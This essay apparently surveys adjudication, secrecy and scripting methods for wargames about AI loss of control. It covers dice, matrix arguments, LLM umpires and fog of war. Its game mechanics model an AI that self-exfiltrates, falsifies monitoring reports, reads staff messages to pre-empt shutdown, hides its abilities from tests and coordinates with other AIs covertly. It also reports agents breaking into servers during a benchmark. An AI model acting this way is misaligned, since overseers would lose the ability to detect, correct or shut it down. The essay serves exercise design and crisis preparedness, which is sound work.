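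Some time pressure will remain, but the staff can at least record which decisions it affected. At the end of RAND's second turn, the facilitator asks the players to evaluate their initial responses. In a longer game, the facilitator could also ask which decisions the players would have changed with ten more minutes. The staff should not use those decisions as evidence of how governments would behave in a real takeoff.

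## Who decides the result of a move, and by what method?

In the Alphabet game, the game master decided on the spot whether the company could keep its research secret, and later thought that dice should have settled it. Umpires have been choosing between judgement and dice for two centuries. The choice determines what the umpire has to know, how long everyone else waits, and whether anyone can check the ruling later.

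### From tables to arguments

In the Prussian Kriegsspiel ("war game") of the 1820s, umpires settled each clash with tables and dice, which determined, for example, the losses when a cannon fired on a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires had turned to their own judgement because the rules were too slow for real operations (Epstein, 2026, *Thumb on the scale*). Their judgement brought its own biases, and both kinds of umpiring have been used ever since.

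Free Kriegsspiel gave only the umpires more freedom. Its players could still only move army pieces on a board, as Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shall We Play a Game?* At RAND in the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists built rival versions of a Cold War game. Hogan and Brennen (2024) use these versions in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* to illustrate the difference between games with a fixed list of moves, whose effects the rules determine, and games in which players may do anything possible in real life.

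Chris Engle, an American game designer, invented matrix games in 1988. In these games, players do part of the umpire's job by arguing about what happens next. The "matrix" is the information in the scenario, such as maps, characters and a problem to solve, that players use to work out what could happen. According to Engle's *Free Engle Matrix Games*, the oldest rules settled disagreements by having each player roll for their own version of events. Players who failed dropped out, and the last remaining version happened.

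Whether to use dice is a separate choice from which of these methods to use. A free-form referee can roll dice, and a game with fixed rules can do without them. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, also separates the influence of chance from how much the referee decides.

### Free-form rulings

In free-form play, the players tell the umpire what they are doing, aloud or in writing. The umpire works out which moves affect each other, decides what happens, and tells each team the part it would know about. Players don't have to learn any rules and can try anything.

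An expert umpire still applies rules, but they are in the umpire's head. Pete Pellegrino of the US Naval War College made this point at a forum summarised in *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022). Experts build their rules from their own experience, which varies greatly, so two of them can rule differently on the same move. In the college's larger games, a cell of experts argues until it settles on one plausible story. Players are often unhappy with that story because it contradicts their expectations, and some stop taking the game seriously.

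The work also grows quickly. In one of the college's games, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. Even with two hours to rule on them, a single umpire would have had about ten seconds for each. Sorting and sequencing the orders before any rulings are made can take a third of the time.

### Arguments and dice

Major Tom Mouat, a British officer who has run matrix games since 1988, describes the usual procedure in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (2020). A player states something that happens, with a measurable result, and gives reasons why it would. The other players give reasons why it might not. A sensible action that nobody challenges succeeds. Otherwise, the facilitator weighs the reasons, and somebody usually rolls dice.

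In recreational games, the player rolls two six-sided dice and needs 7 or more, adding 1 for each good reason and subtracting 1 for each good objection. When the arguments are evenly balanced, the move has a 58 per cent chance of success, and Mouat likes this slight bias because it moves the story forward. The facilitator has to stop players from padding their lists, perhaps by counting a compelling reason twice and treating three weak ones as one. If the roll fails, the objections help explain why the move failed.

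De Nooijer and Stolk's *REAIM War Game* is a well-documented example about AI, written for a summit on responsible military AI at the request of the Dutch foreign and defence ministries. Student teams play two fictional countries, two companies, a drug cartel, insurgents, cyber criminals and aid organisations. A team announces an order and defends it, the others argue for or against it, and the facilitator sets the chance of success in steps of 10 per cent. The team then rolls a ten-sided die. If the chance is 70 per cent, for example, the order succeeds on a roll of 7 or lower.

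A roll well below the target tends to bring extra benefits, and one well above it does extra harm. On the worst roll, which comes up one time in 20, the player rolls again, with an even chance of a further mishap, such as a fatal error in an AI system. For fighting between units, a printed table fixes what each margin above or below the target means, from a forced retreat to destruction, so players can argue about the odds of a battle but not about its consequences.

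One small rule would transfer well to loss-of-control games. A team that claims its AI will help must turn over a card proving that the AI has the relevant ability. Players can still argue about how much the AI helps, but they can't invent new abilities during the argument.

### Fixed rules

Epstein's own exercise shows that a rule can leave little to judgement. A player states the odds of success, and a formula converts them into the minimum roll needed on a 20-sided die. The formula subtracts the odds from 100, divides by five and adds one. Odds of 60 per cent therefore require a roll of at least 9, which has a 60 per cent chance. Each reason in favour then adds 1 to the roll and each objection subtracts 1, up to a limit of three either way. With two more reasons than objections, the chance rises to 70 per cent.

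Anyone who applies this rule to the same move gets the same odds. But the odds start at whatever the player claims, even if that is 90 per cent. The Naval War College's version of fixed rules avoids this problem by using tables drawn from independent data. The college also has a compromise called semi-rigid adjudication, in which the rules produce a result that the lead umpire may change.

### Experts and votes

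An umpire who doesn't know whether a move is technically possible can ask people who do. Mouat recommends an expert panel for technical subjects such as hacking, if its members can explain their reasons. For conflicts between people he prefers role-play, citing research showing that it predicts decisions better than expert opinion. In a loss-of-control game, a panel could judge whether a model can get past a firewall, while the person playing a cloud company decides whether the company will help search for the model.

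The players can also vote on the odds. Each chooses a card showing a probability, and the umpire combines the answers. Mouat's handbook favours the most common answer because it is quickest to find. Epstein's panel used the median, the middle answer, which extreme opinions affect less. These methods can give very different results. If seven players choose 10, 10, 40, 50, 60, 60 and 60 per cent, the most common answer is 60, the median is 50 and the average is 41.

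Voters are supposed to ignore which side they are on, which Mouat admits is difficult for competitive players. He also warns that crowds judge badly when everyone thinks alike. A group of AI safety researchers might agree that a model has a 90 per cent chance of escaping mostly because they have read the same things. Recording every vote as well as the result is useful because a wide spread gives participants something to discuss in the debrief.

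### A lab tries to cut off its model

In an invented case, a lab suspects that its newest model has copied itself to outside servers. The lab's player cuts the model's network connections, cancels its passwords and asks a cloud company to search for copies. A turn earlier, the AI player had secretly told the umpire that the model was sending a copy abroad.

The umpire should first decide whether the copy exists. If one roll decides both that and whether the lab finds the copy, a good argument by the lab can mean that the model never escaped. Here the umpire decides that the copy arrived, and then has to rule on the search.

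A free-form umpire considers which machines the lab can reach. The lab can shut down its own within the hour, but it has no access to servers abroad, and the cloud company will want legal advice first. The umpire announces that the model has gone quiet and privately tells the AI player that a copy is still running. This may take two minutes if the umpire knows roughly how cloud companies work.

In a matrix game, the lab's player would claim that no copy of the model is running by the end of the turn, because the lab controls its data centres, such a large file leaves traces in network records, and the cloud company would be afraid to refuse help. The cloud company's player objects that the company can't search customers' servers without a court order, and a rival lab's player suggests that the model may have altered the records. With three reasons against two objections, the lab has a 72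 per cent chance of success on a roll of two dice.

The AI player has a better objection, that the copy is in another country under a false name. This would lower the lab's chance to 58 per cent, but saying it aloud would reveal the copy to everyone. The umpire can instead accept the objection on a slip of paper and quietly subtract 1 from the roll.

With fixed rules, the umpire works out the odds from a sheet. The sheet might start the lab's chance of success at 90 per cent, then subtract 20 points for each turn in which the model could have copied itself and 10 for each level of the model's ability. After one turn, with a level-three model, the lab has a 40 per cent chance. The gap between 72 and 40 per cent is not evidence about real models, because it comes from the players' persuasiveness in the first case and the designer's guesses in the second.

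| Method | What somebody must know | Rough time for this move | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form ruling | How the lab, the cloud company and the model would behave | 2 minutes | The result, and the reasons if the umpire writes them down |
| Matrix argument | Enough for players to find good reasons and for the umpire to weigh them | 5 to 10 minutes | Reasons, objections, odds and roll |
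| Fixed rules | The model's level and the time it had, plus numbers set before the game | Under a minute | Every input and the roll |
| Expert panel or vote | Enough to put a number on the odds | 3 to 5 minutes | Each person's estimate and the spread |

These times are guesses, but the total can be longer than a turn. At five minutes an argument, the eight policy moves in a turn of Intelligence Rising would take 40 minutes, a little longer than the whole turn. The Endgame's 13 or so teams would need more than an hour for a round that lasted about half an hour. Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer who spoke at the Naval War College forum, likewise thinks matrix-style games work best with few players.

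Fixed rules are quickest until the lab player does something the rule sheet doesn't cover, such as leaving one server connected as bait or promising to preserve the model if it reveals its copies. An umpire with only the sheet then has to refuse the move or make up a result. A free-form umpire can rule on it at once, and players in a matrix game can argue about what would happen.

### Where the AI games stand

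Matlin and colleagues sort wargames by how freely the players can choose their moves and, separately, by how freely the umpire can choose the results. The AI Futures exercise leaves both the players and the umpire free to choose, except that the forecast supplies a default timetable. In The Treacherous Turn, the rules set how many resources the AI uses to think, and the game master improvises the humans' reactions. RAND's players can recommend anything, but nobody decides what results from the recommendation.

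Intelligence Rising uses different methods for research and policy within the same turn. Fixed rules and dice decide the results of research. For each policy action, the facilitator judges how hard it is, and then dice decide the result. The fixed rules keep the research race moving, which leaves the facilitator more time and attention for treaties, bribes and blockades. Rulings are difficult when a policy action is meant to affect research, for example by slowing down a rival's.

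The Endgame, which had no resource limits, went furthest towards free play. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, Phoenix trusted players not to abuse the lack of limits. The designer who wrote that critique thinks that without even a simple resource system, a team can do too much in one turn for the simulation to be useful.

In that session, the three players on the public's team launched some sort of coup against the US government after two rounds of grumbling and anxiety, and the game ended with the conflict unresolved. Players also had no way to know what would happen if two teams' declarations clashed, or if one team's action wrecked the whole AI industry.

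Limits on chips and money would answer part of this criticism by stopping a lab from training three models in one round. But a coup depends on whether soldiers and officials obey, so the umpire would still need a way to rule on it. Matrix games use a cruder limit, in which a player normally gets one argument a turn and has to give reasons for it. Teaching that rule in The Endgame would have taken almost no time, but hearing all 13 arguments would have been impossible.

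### Rulings without precedents

Military umpires who use tables can draw on a lot of evidence. The Naval War College's Halsey programme, in which students repeatedly fight the same few campaigns, takes its numbers from weapons tests, exercises, intelligence assessments and previous games. But Craig Koerner, who spoke for the programme, said nobody really knows how to model a headquarters overwhelmed by too much happening at once.

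The designer of a loss-of-control game has far less. Mouat's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (2025) classes politics, influence and cyber operations as unmeasurable, because they depend mostly on human nature or lack data, and an AI escape involves all three. Real incidents are beginning to supply some facts. Epstein's exercise concerns one from July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few incidents can show that something is possible, but they can't fill in a table of odds for models that nobody has built yet.

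Argument works better than a model when nobody knows the numbers the model would need. Sepinsky recommends debate-style rulings for such exploratory topics, and for times when "good enough" is the best available. But an argument can only draw on what the people in the room believe. Engle (2025) writes in *What are Social Matrix Games* that such games simulate human imagination, not the world. If a player drops a ball, the result shows what the players think physics would do. He concludes that matrix games can suggest possibilities but can't supply probabilities.

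Under his latest rules, any player may challenge a move, and each challenge is a 50/50 roll. If three teams challenge a worldwide shutdown of AI, it has one chance in eight of happening, which may be a fair picture of political opposition. But if three teams challenge a claim that a model can copy itself through a particular network connection, the claim has the same odds, whatever the facts about the connection.

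Technical claims cause trouble for free-form umpires too, because the person who knows most about the subject may be a player with a stake in the result. An engineer who plays a lab can describe its monitoring system in so much detail that an umpire from a foreign ministry has no basis for doubting the description. Two engineers on opposing teams can stall the session by arguing over technical details. Before the game, the umpire can ask an outside specialist for odds on the half-dozen technical questions most likely to come up, such as how long a copy of the AI would take to transfer. Players then argue only about circumstances that might change those odds.

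### Handing the rulings to a language model

A language model can read a move that no designer foresaw and produce a ruling in seconds, so it is an obvious candidate for free-form umpire. Hogan and Brennen's 2024 system, Snow Globe, was an early attempt. It collected the players' plans and told the model to combine them into an account of the next month. The designers got events that no player had planned, such as riots, just by adding an instruction to include unexpected consequences.

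A test of the program used a tabletop exercise about an AI incident, in which participants draw an incident at random and respond to a series of complications. The program finished in under a minute, while a small group of people may need twenty minutes or more. However, it was faster partly because a single simulated player stood in for the whole group, which removed the discussion that people hold such exercises to have.

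A second test used two invented countries that wanted the same province. In 20 runs of each scenario, the simulation produced armed conflict once when both leaders wanted peace above all, four times when one was willing to fight, and 14 times when both were. The results varied sensibly with the leaders' aims. But the model wrote the leaders' plans as well as the outcomes, so the test can't show how well it would umpire a game with human players. Hogan and Brennen also advise against trusting the raw frequencies.

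When the rulings were poor, the model had usually repeated itself from one move to the next or invented plans that no player had made. Invented plans would be a worse problem with human players, since someone playing a president might be told that she had ordered a missile strike when she had not. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes later games, starting in April 2025, in which people played with or against simulated characters.

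The review by Matlin and colleagues covers 100 works from 2020 to 2025 on AI as a player or umpire. Research moved sharply towards games with free-form moves, but few projects had tried to automate games in which the umpire can also decide results freely, as is usual in simulations of AI crises. In early experiments with a scripted wargame, off-the-shelf models reasoned poorly, made things up and broke the rules. Those models are now old, so the findings are more useful as a list of things to test for than as a description of current systems.

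Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, which borrows its starting scenario from *AI 2027*, has an AI model decide the result of every move. Five teams each submit one to three secret actions in ordinary language. The model processes them all together, describes the new state of the world and updates four private scores for each team. A human game master who spent two minutes on each action would need half an hour for a round with the maximum of 15. The players' part of a round lasts six and a half minutes, so six rounds take about 40 minutes plus the model's processing time.

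Under Contrary Sim's rules, there are no dice and no luck, and results are supposed to depend on the quality of each team's strategy. This is doubtful, because a model can rule differently on the same move. Epstein had a model rule twice on 378 actions from nine games with scripted players, keeping every die roll the same. When the model set the difficulty by its own judgement, the second run changed whether 14 to 16 per cent of the actions succeeded. When the model only adjusted a number set by the rules, 3 to 6 per cent changed. Contrary Sim works differently, but its model improvises every result, so chance probably still affects them.

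The choice of method made more difference than the choice of model. In one of Epstein's examples, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and the die shows 10. The rules give a target of 9 and a bonus of 2, so the action succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set the target at 12 with no bonus, so the action failed. Replacing one company's model with another's added only about three percentage points to the changes a repeat run would cause anyway, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that.

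A panel of four models from different companies didn't make weak rulings easy to spot. It reversed 40 of the results that the rules had produced, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An organiser who checked only the success rate would notice almost no change. The rulings on which the models disagreed most were also no more likely to be reversed than the others. The models could answer that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 individual judgements. A human expert asked whether an escaped model could hide for a month ought to give that answer fairly often.

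In Epstein's pilot, a model also twice refused to rule on a move that its safety filter had linked to biological weapons. No model refused in the main experiment, but loss-of-control games often include cyberattacks and engineered diseases, so the staff need a person ready to take over. The results come from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the experiments used the author's own game software. The study had no human umpires for comparison, so it can't show whether people would be more consistent or whether any of the rulings was right.

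*Should I use AI in my wargame?*, by two RAND gamers in Defense One, puts the risk of using AI highest where the subject and the game are both new, because there is nothing to check the AI's output against. A first attempt at a loss-of-control game is new in both ways. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, objects that models playing wargames provide data about models and not about human behaviour. This objection is weaker when a model only umpires, since people still make the decisions, though they will soon start to choose moves they expect the umpire to favour.

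Epstein proposes, for evaluations in general, keeping a mechanical ledger of everything staff can count and leaving only the rest to a judge. For the lab that cuts off its model, the ledger would hold the date of the copy, the passwords still in use and the computing power the copy can pay for. The cloud company's player would decide whether to help. The umpire, human or machine, would decide only whether the searchers would recognise the copy if they came across it, and would give a short written reason.

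## How are secrets kept, and how are they found out?

When the lab in the last example cut off its model, only the AI player and the umpire knew that a copy had already left the lab. If the lab's player had known too, they would have had little to find out. Wargamers call such partial and unreliable knowledge the fog of war. A loss-of-control exercise needs some of it, because players can't practise detecting a dangerous AI if they already know it is dangerous.

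### What there is to hide

Players in these games may want to hide at least five things, and in reality different people would know each of them.

| Secret | Who would probably know | How others might find out |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's abilities | The AI, perhaps, and the lab as far as its tests reach | The lab releases the model, or something goes wrong |
| A lab's progress | Its managers and researchers, and perhaps its government | Spies, departing staff, or large orders for chips and electricity |
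| Covert action by a state | The leader, an intelligence agency and a few officials | The victim sees the damage and has to guess who did it |
| A private deal | Both sides and their aides | One side leaks it or breaks it |
| Monitoring results | The lab's security and safety staff, and any AI that handles the logs | A whistleblower or an inspector |

Few games have enough players to reproduce the middle column. A real chief executive might not know what the company's own safety staff have found, but one person playing the whole company will know. A team of two or three can reproduce this ignorance if the umpire gives the test results only to the member who plays the safety staff, who then decides what to tell the chief executive.

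Players also tend to know too much about their rivals. After the Alphabet game, China's player thought real politicians would not have seen so clearly that the company was working on an AGI that could take over the world.

### Rooms, slips and reports

The simplest method is to hide nothing and ask players to ignore what their characters wouldn't know. Adler, playing the AI, sat directly across the table from the players acting as the US president and chief of staff, where everyone could hear whatever anyone said aloud. Gamers call it metagaming when players use such knowledge anyway. According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, The Endgame relied on its players not to do this.

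Players who overhear the AI's plan can distort the game even when they try to be fair. A player acting as president, for example, may ignore warning signs that a real president would have acted on. The umpire can reduce both this problem and deliberate use of overheard information by asking players to say what evidence their character has before they move against the AI.

Separate rooms or private online channels let players make deals out of others' hearing, so no one has to pretend not to have heard them. In Contrary Research's game, the teams talk for two minutes in front of everyone and then for two minutes in the corners of the room, where they may go back on what they just promised.

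Written orders let teams move in secret. In Intelligence Rising, every move is secret until the facilitator resolves the turn, and a team can keep a policy move or its research plan hidden after that. Under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, at least one of a team's two policy moves each round must be public, so rivals learn something every round. If a team announces only one move, rivals can also infer that it is probably hiding another.

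In the military game by de Nooijer and Stolk, players learn of a cyber operation but not who ordered it. Five of the eight factions may each hand in two written orders a turn. The control cell checks how the orders would affect the rest of the world, sorts them into groups and announces them one by one without saying who gave them. A disastrous roll or active protection by the target may expose the faction responsible.

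This compromise would suit a loss-of-control game. The umpire could announce that a very large file has been copied out of a lab, and the players would have to work out whether a spy, a criminal or the model itself did it. The staff wouldn't need to brief the teams one at a time, and nobody would sit idle. The unexplained attack in RAND's Robot Insurgency creates similar uncertainty.

Staff can also give players incomplete or false information. *Responding to the Unknown* (Tkeshelashvili and Tang, 2025) describes a crisis simulation in Washington that used ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss-of-control incident at an AI lab. If every report in a game is true, players soon treat reports as facts, but a real president can't assume that reports are true.

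The umpire can make reports unreliable by drawing them from two stacks of ten cards. For example, when a rival is hiding something, the umpire might draw from a stack with six warnings and four all-clears, and otherwise from a stack with one warning and nine all-clears. If a rival is hiding something in one turn out of four, a warning is correct two times out of three, and an all-clear is wrong about one time in eight. A warning then gives a president a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to start a war.

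### How Alphabet's secret failed

In the Alphabet game, the American team had privately agreed to ignore the company's research on cyber weapons, which would have broken the international agreement that the American team and Alphabet had both signed. Alphabet's player instead assigned its researchers to human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI, and wanted to hide the work. But the player did not really understand how secret actions worked or what they allowed, and so did the research openly, which appalled the other teams.

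Alphabet's player misunderstood the rules and openly assigned researchers to the project, so the game master could no longer hide it. No spies had discovered it. The game master thought the company could plausibly have kept the work secret, because it had more cyber power than the US government, and later wished that dice had decided the matter. A real company that meant to break an agreement would be unlikely to disclose the work.

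China's player, by contrast, had played before and kept the cyber build-up secret from the first round onward, using moves that would be hard to trace and friendly diplomacy that distracted the Americans from looking for it. To the American player, China seemed to have suddenly come close to a decisive advantage. China's player admitted that knowing the game had been a little unfair to the others.

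A practice round would probably have prevented Alphabet's mistake. Each team could write one harmless secret order and see how the umpire handles it. The order form could also have a "secret" box next to the research plan and each policy move, so newcomers don't have to remember the option exists.

### From order to discovery

Suppose that Alphabet's player had known how to hide the project. The numbers and rules in this example are invented.

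The player writes an order before anyone sees the company's research plan. The order assigns three of the company's five talent points to AGI and includes a cover story that all five are working on safety. Without the cover story, the other players would notice that three talent points were missing and start asking questions.

The umpire checks that the company has the people and computers it needs, then compares the order with everyone else's. The American team may have ordered an inspection of Alphabet, for example, or China may be bribing one of the company's researchers for another reason, and either could uncover the project by accident. Only someone who sees all the orders can notice these overlaps, which is the main reason to have a control cell.

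If nothing gives the project away, the umpire rolls for detection. The game master's remark about cyber power concerned only the United States, but by that stage China was much stronger in cyber than anyone else, so each rival needs its own roll. A rival's chance of finding out can be set at 50 per cent, plus 10 percentage points for each point of cyber power it has above Alphabet's, or minus 10 for each point below. If Alphabet has 5, the United States 4 and China 8, the Americans have a 40 per cent chance and the Chinese 80 per cent.

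| | China finds out | China does not find out |
|---|---|---|
| United States finds out | 32% | 8% |
| United States does not find out | 48% | 12% |

A single roll at the American odds would keep the secret 60 per cent of the time. With separate rolls, it would stay hidden from both governments only 12 per cent of the time, and the most likely result would be that China alone finds out. China's player would then have to decide whether to attack, tell the Americans or demand a share of the results. In the actual game, everyone found out together, so nobody faced this choice.

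The project has only about a 1 per cent chance of staying hidden from both governments through the second turn. A designer who wants secrets to last should therefore set the starting chance of detection well below 50 per cent. The umpire should also roll out of sight for every rival each turn, even when nobody is hiding anything, or players will take the sound of dice as a warning.

The roll can also determine how much leaks. The Americans find something if a ten-sided die shows 4 or lower. On a 3 or 4, they might learn only that Alphabet's safety team has stopped publishing. On a 2, they learn that the company has a secret project, and on a 1, that the project is AGI. The umpire passes this to the American team on a slip of paper and tells Alphabet's player nothing, so that player doesn't know whether the cover story still works.

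Once a secret starts to leak, players can spread the news. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes Watch the Skies, a megagame in which one player runs the global news network and writes hourly bulletins based on interviews with the others. If a loss-of-control game included a journalist, the umpire could turn a weak detection result into an anonymous tip. The journalist would have to question other players before printing it, and Alphabet's player would have to lie to the journalist to keep the secret, rather than rely on a die roll.

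### When the AI reads the logs

An AI system may have much more information than anyone it deals with. If a lab uses its model to run the lab's security, the model can monitor logins, alarms and what staff write about the model, while the staff may see little beyond its summaries. They could end up planning a shutdown in messages that the model reads first, and checking its behaviour in records that it keeps.

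In an exercise, the AI player can easily end up with less information than the humans, because the other players can whisper or pass notes that it never sees. A few rules can restore the AI's information advantage without making everybody wait.

The designer can decide in advance which of the players' messages the staff will copy to the AI player. At first, the AI might see only what people ask it. Once a company adopts it for office work, it also reads the company's internal messages, and once it runs security, it reads the logs and alarms too. In an online game, the staff can give the AI player access to a company's private channel as soon as the company adopts the AI. In a tabletop game, players can write their messages with carbon paper, and the second copy goes to the AI player.

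The person playing the AI can't read as fast as a model. If 12 players write two notes each per round and the AI player spends half a minute on each, reading takes 12 minutes of a half-hour round. The AI player could name two subjects before the round, such as shutdown and retraining, and a staff member would pass on only the notes that mention them.

The human players should have a limited way to communicate without the AI finding out. They could mark a note "in person", which means that the characters met without phones or computers and the AI can't read it. If each team gets two such notes per round, it has to choose whom to tell. A lab might be able to plan the shutdown of its own machines this way, but an international shutdown would involve so many people that the AI would almost certainly find out.

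An AI that keeps the records can falsify them. The staff could prepare an accurate version and a falsely reassuring version of each monitoring report and let the AI player choose which one the lab receives, which takes a few seconds. To make lying risky, the umpire could secretly roll a six-sided die for each false report. On a 1, an engineer notices that the report conflicts with another record. After four false reports, there is a 52 per cent chance that the lab has caught at least one.

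The umpire needs a similar rule for what to tell a lab that tests its model when the AI's real abilities are private. If the AI player has a budget of five points a round, the test could show the AI's real tier of ability minus the points it spent on hiding. An AI at tier 4 that spends two points on hiding would look like one at tier 2. It would have only three points left for other work, so unusually slow research would give the lab a clue. The AI player could keep the real tier on a face-down card, like the ability cards in de Nooijer and Stolk's game.

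If there are several AIs, they may communicate where no human is looking. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 posts by AI agents that had used an obscure German wiki to share answers, although they were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. A game with two AI players can represent this with a notebook that they pass back and forth, or with an online channel that only they and the control cell can see. They can plot while the other players negotiate, so the round doesn't need extra time.

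The other players should have some chance of noticing when AIs communicate in secret. A lab that pays for monitoring might learn how many messages the AIs exchanged that round but not what was in them. If one person plays several AIs, the designer should consider limiting what those AIs can tell each other. Otherwise they will coordinate perfectly, because one person knows all their plans. Such coordination might be much harder for real systems.

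### What secrecy costs

Secret moves take staff time. In Intelligence Rising, the four teams can together make up to four secret policy moves and four secret research plans in a round of about half an hour. If each takes two minutes, the facilitator would spend 16 minutes on private rulings. Players can negotiate during some of that time, but the facilitator then misses the negotiations. Facilitators need to keep track of the world and the story to tell which secrets conflict, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that parallel video calls and private messages made this tracking harder in online games.

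A second member of staff helps the control cell keep track of private deals, and so does a rule that certain deals take effect only once the control cell confirms them. In de Nooijer and Stolk's game, factions may promise each other anything, but before one can give another access to an AI capability, someone from each has to go to the control cell, which confirms the transfer. A loss-of-control game could require the same for transfers of computing power, money and copies of a model. The control cell would then know about every deal that changes what a team can do, and could ignore the rest.

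Software can handle much of the paperwork. In Contrary Research's game, the AI model that rules on the secret actions also sends each team private feedback and writes the public account of the round, which has to describe what happened without revealing who did it. Human facilitators have the same difficulty. In the early free-form version of Intelligence Rising, according to CSER, the facilitator narrated the results of every action, including the secret ones.

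Some exercises can avoid nearly all the work of keeping secrets. RAND's players all advise the same president, so they have little reason to hide anything from each other. In a game about a race between companies, the designer mainly needs to hide the companies' research, and in a game with an AI player, what that player is doing. If the designer hides everything, players may spend much of a three-hour session waiting for slips of paper.

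Secrecy also gives the control cell more power over the outcome. Other teams can object to the umpire's ruling on a public move, but only the team that made a secret move can object to the ruling on it, and that team may not know what the ruling was based on. Staff who write the intelligence reports also influence what a president worries about.

A private conversation with the game master can change the course of a game. In the Alphabet game, China's player had once imagined invading the United States but was seriously considering only anonymous cyberattacks. On a private call, the game master mentioned that other countries would condone the use of military force, and the attack on Alphabet's headquarters followed. The game master may well have been answering a reasonable question, but no other player heard the answer, so none could argue that other countries would react differently.

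Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that some games use separate adjudicators, known as a white cell, when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. Two umpires who must agree on a secret ruling are less likely to act on one person's hunch, although they may share assumptions. The staff can also log each secret order, the odds they set before rolling, the result, and what they told each player. Contrary Research's game reveals every team's scores and hidden objectives at the end. If the staff also released the log before the debrief, players could challenge rulings they had no chance to dispute during play.

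## Which events should be scripted in advance?

In a simulation, the umpire usually writes a spy's report to the player acting as president a few minutes before delivering it. Staff write other events weeks before the players arrive. A designer has to decide how many events, or "injects", to prepare in advance and whether the players' actions can change them.

### The list of events

People who plan exercises for storms and epidemics have worked out the most detailed scripting methods, because many agencies must respond to the same disaster at once. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), the US government's handbook for such exercises, planners of the larger ones meet to build a master scenario events list. For each event, they agree on the time, who sends the message, who receives it and what the recipient should do. They also prepare contingency injects, which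 staff use only if the players need prompting.

Staff then copy each event onto a form. Massachusetts's *Master Scenario Events List (MSEL) Inject Form* has spaces for the expected and actual times, so staff can later see which events came late. Oregon's template for exercise staff, the *Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, has a section for the ground truth, meaning what has actually happened in the scenario. In a loss-of-control exercise, the designer would record there whether and when the AI has copied itself before writing any clue about it. Otherwise two clues may contradict each other, and the players will treat the mistake as evidence.

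An *MSEL Inject Form* (2015) from a health-care exercise contains a typical message, in which a staff member phones to report that a thunderstorm has damaged the emergency centre and tells the players to move to the backup centre. The caller begins and ends with "This is an exercise", which is a sensible precaution for any message about an escaped AI model, since somebody may forward it. Telling the players what to do suits a test of whether they can move to a backup centre, but a cabinet practising for a loss of control has to work out the response for itself, so its messages should report events without giving instructions.

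### Four ways to supply events

In a linear script, the same events happen in the same order whatever the players do. In a branching script, staff prepare several versions of an event, and the players' decisions determine which one happens. Staff can also draw events at random from a deck, or the umpire can invent them in response to the players' actions.

| Method | Work before the game | Work during the game | Players' power over events | Comparing groups |
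|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear script | One version of each event | Almost none | None | Easy |
| Branching script | Several versions of each event | Choosing the version | Only where the designer foresaw the choice | Only among groups on the same branch |
| Random draw | A deck of events | Drawing, and checking that the event still makes sense | Little | Hard, unless every group gets the same draw |
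| Umpire's invention | The ground truth and a lot of reading | Writing between turns | Great | Hard |

Branching scripts grow quickly. If the players choose among three courses of action each turn, and every choice leads to a different event, a four-turn game needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 events, of which each group sees four. Letting the branches rejoin reduces this number. If later events depend only on whether the players have cut off the data centres, the designer needs two versions of each, for a total of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 events.

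Branching also leaves less evidence about each branch. If four groups play a game with two branches, and each group is equally likely to take either, there is a five-in-eight chance that one branch gets at most one group, which is too few to compare.

With a random draw, nobody can suspect the staff of choosing an event to rescue one team or punish another, but an important event may never come up. If staff draw five cards from a deck of 12, a particular card, such as a whistleblower at the lab, has a 42 per cent chance of appearing in any one session and a 12 per cent chance of not appearing in any of four sessions. Cards can also contradict the story. The whistleblower makes no sense if the players have already closed the lab, so each card needs a condition for discarding it.

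An umpire who invents events during the game can respond to anything the players do, but needs time to write. A 2007 post on the policy-gaming blog that published *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009) describes the procedure William Jones recommended after decades of work on games at RAND. After each move, the staff collect every team's written orders, decide the results, pick the next date worth playing, and write new scenario papers for it. If this took half an hour, the players would spend a quarter of a two-hour exercise waiting.

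The same blog summarises a 1973 RAND guide in which Peter deLeon considers how to get players to act. Designers can start the game so far into a crisis that the players have to respond, or start earlier and have the staff raise the pressure if the players are too cautious. DeLeon thought the late start was more useful for less knowledgeable players, such as students, because professionals could bring on a crisis themselves with some prompting. RAND's AGI exercises give even experienced officials a ready-made crisis, probably because two hours is too short for them to create their own.

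### Robot Insurgency, turn by turn

The players in Robot Insurgency joined a crisis that was already under way. The expert briefed them using intelligence reports and public information about the cyberattack, and reports of similar attacks in other countries. The fictional US government did not yet know who was responsible, but was already considering shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents and taking military action against states that seemed to be involved. The players then discussed options that their fictional staffs had prepared.

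Prepared options save time, since a group without them may spend most of its hour coming up with some. DeLeon warned that a menu of options can make some choices look more attractive than others and discourage players from inventing their own. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the options between runs to sharpen the discussion, so the menu affected what people talked about.

A note-taker recorded what the players asked for and what their arguments implied they would need. It would help to mark which ideas came from the staff's menu. For example, players in all four runs doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown, but the scenario had already raised the idea, so their doubts don't show that officials would have thought of a shutdown unprompted.

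The players' advice depended mostly on who they blamed. If China had attacked, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The first response conflicts with the other two, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

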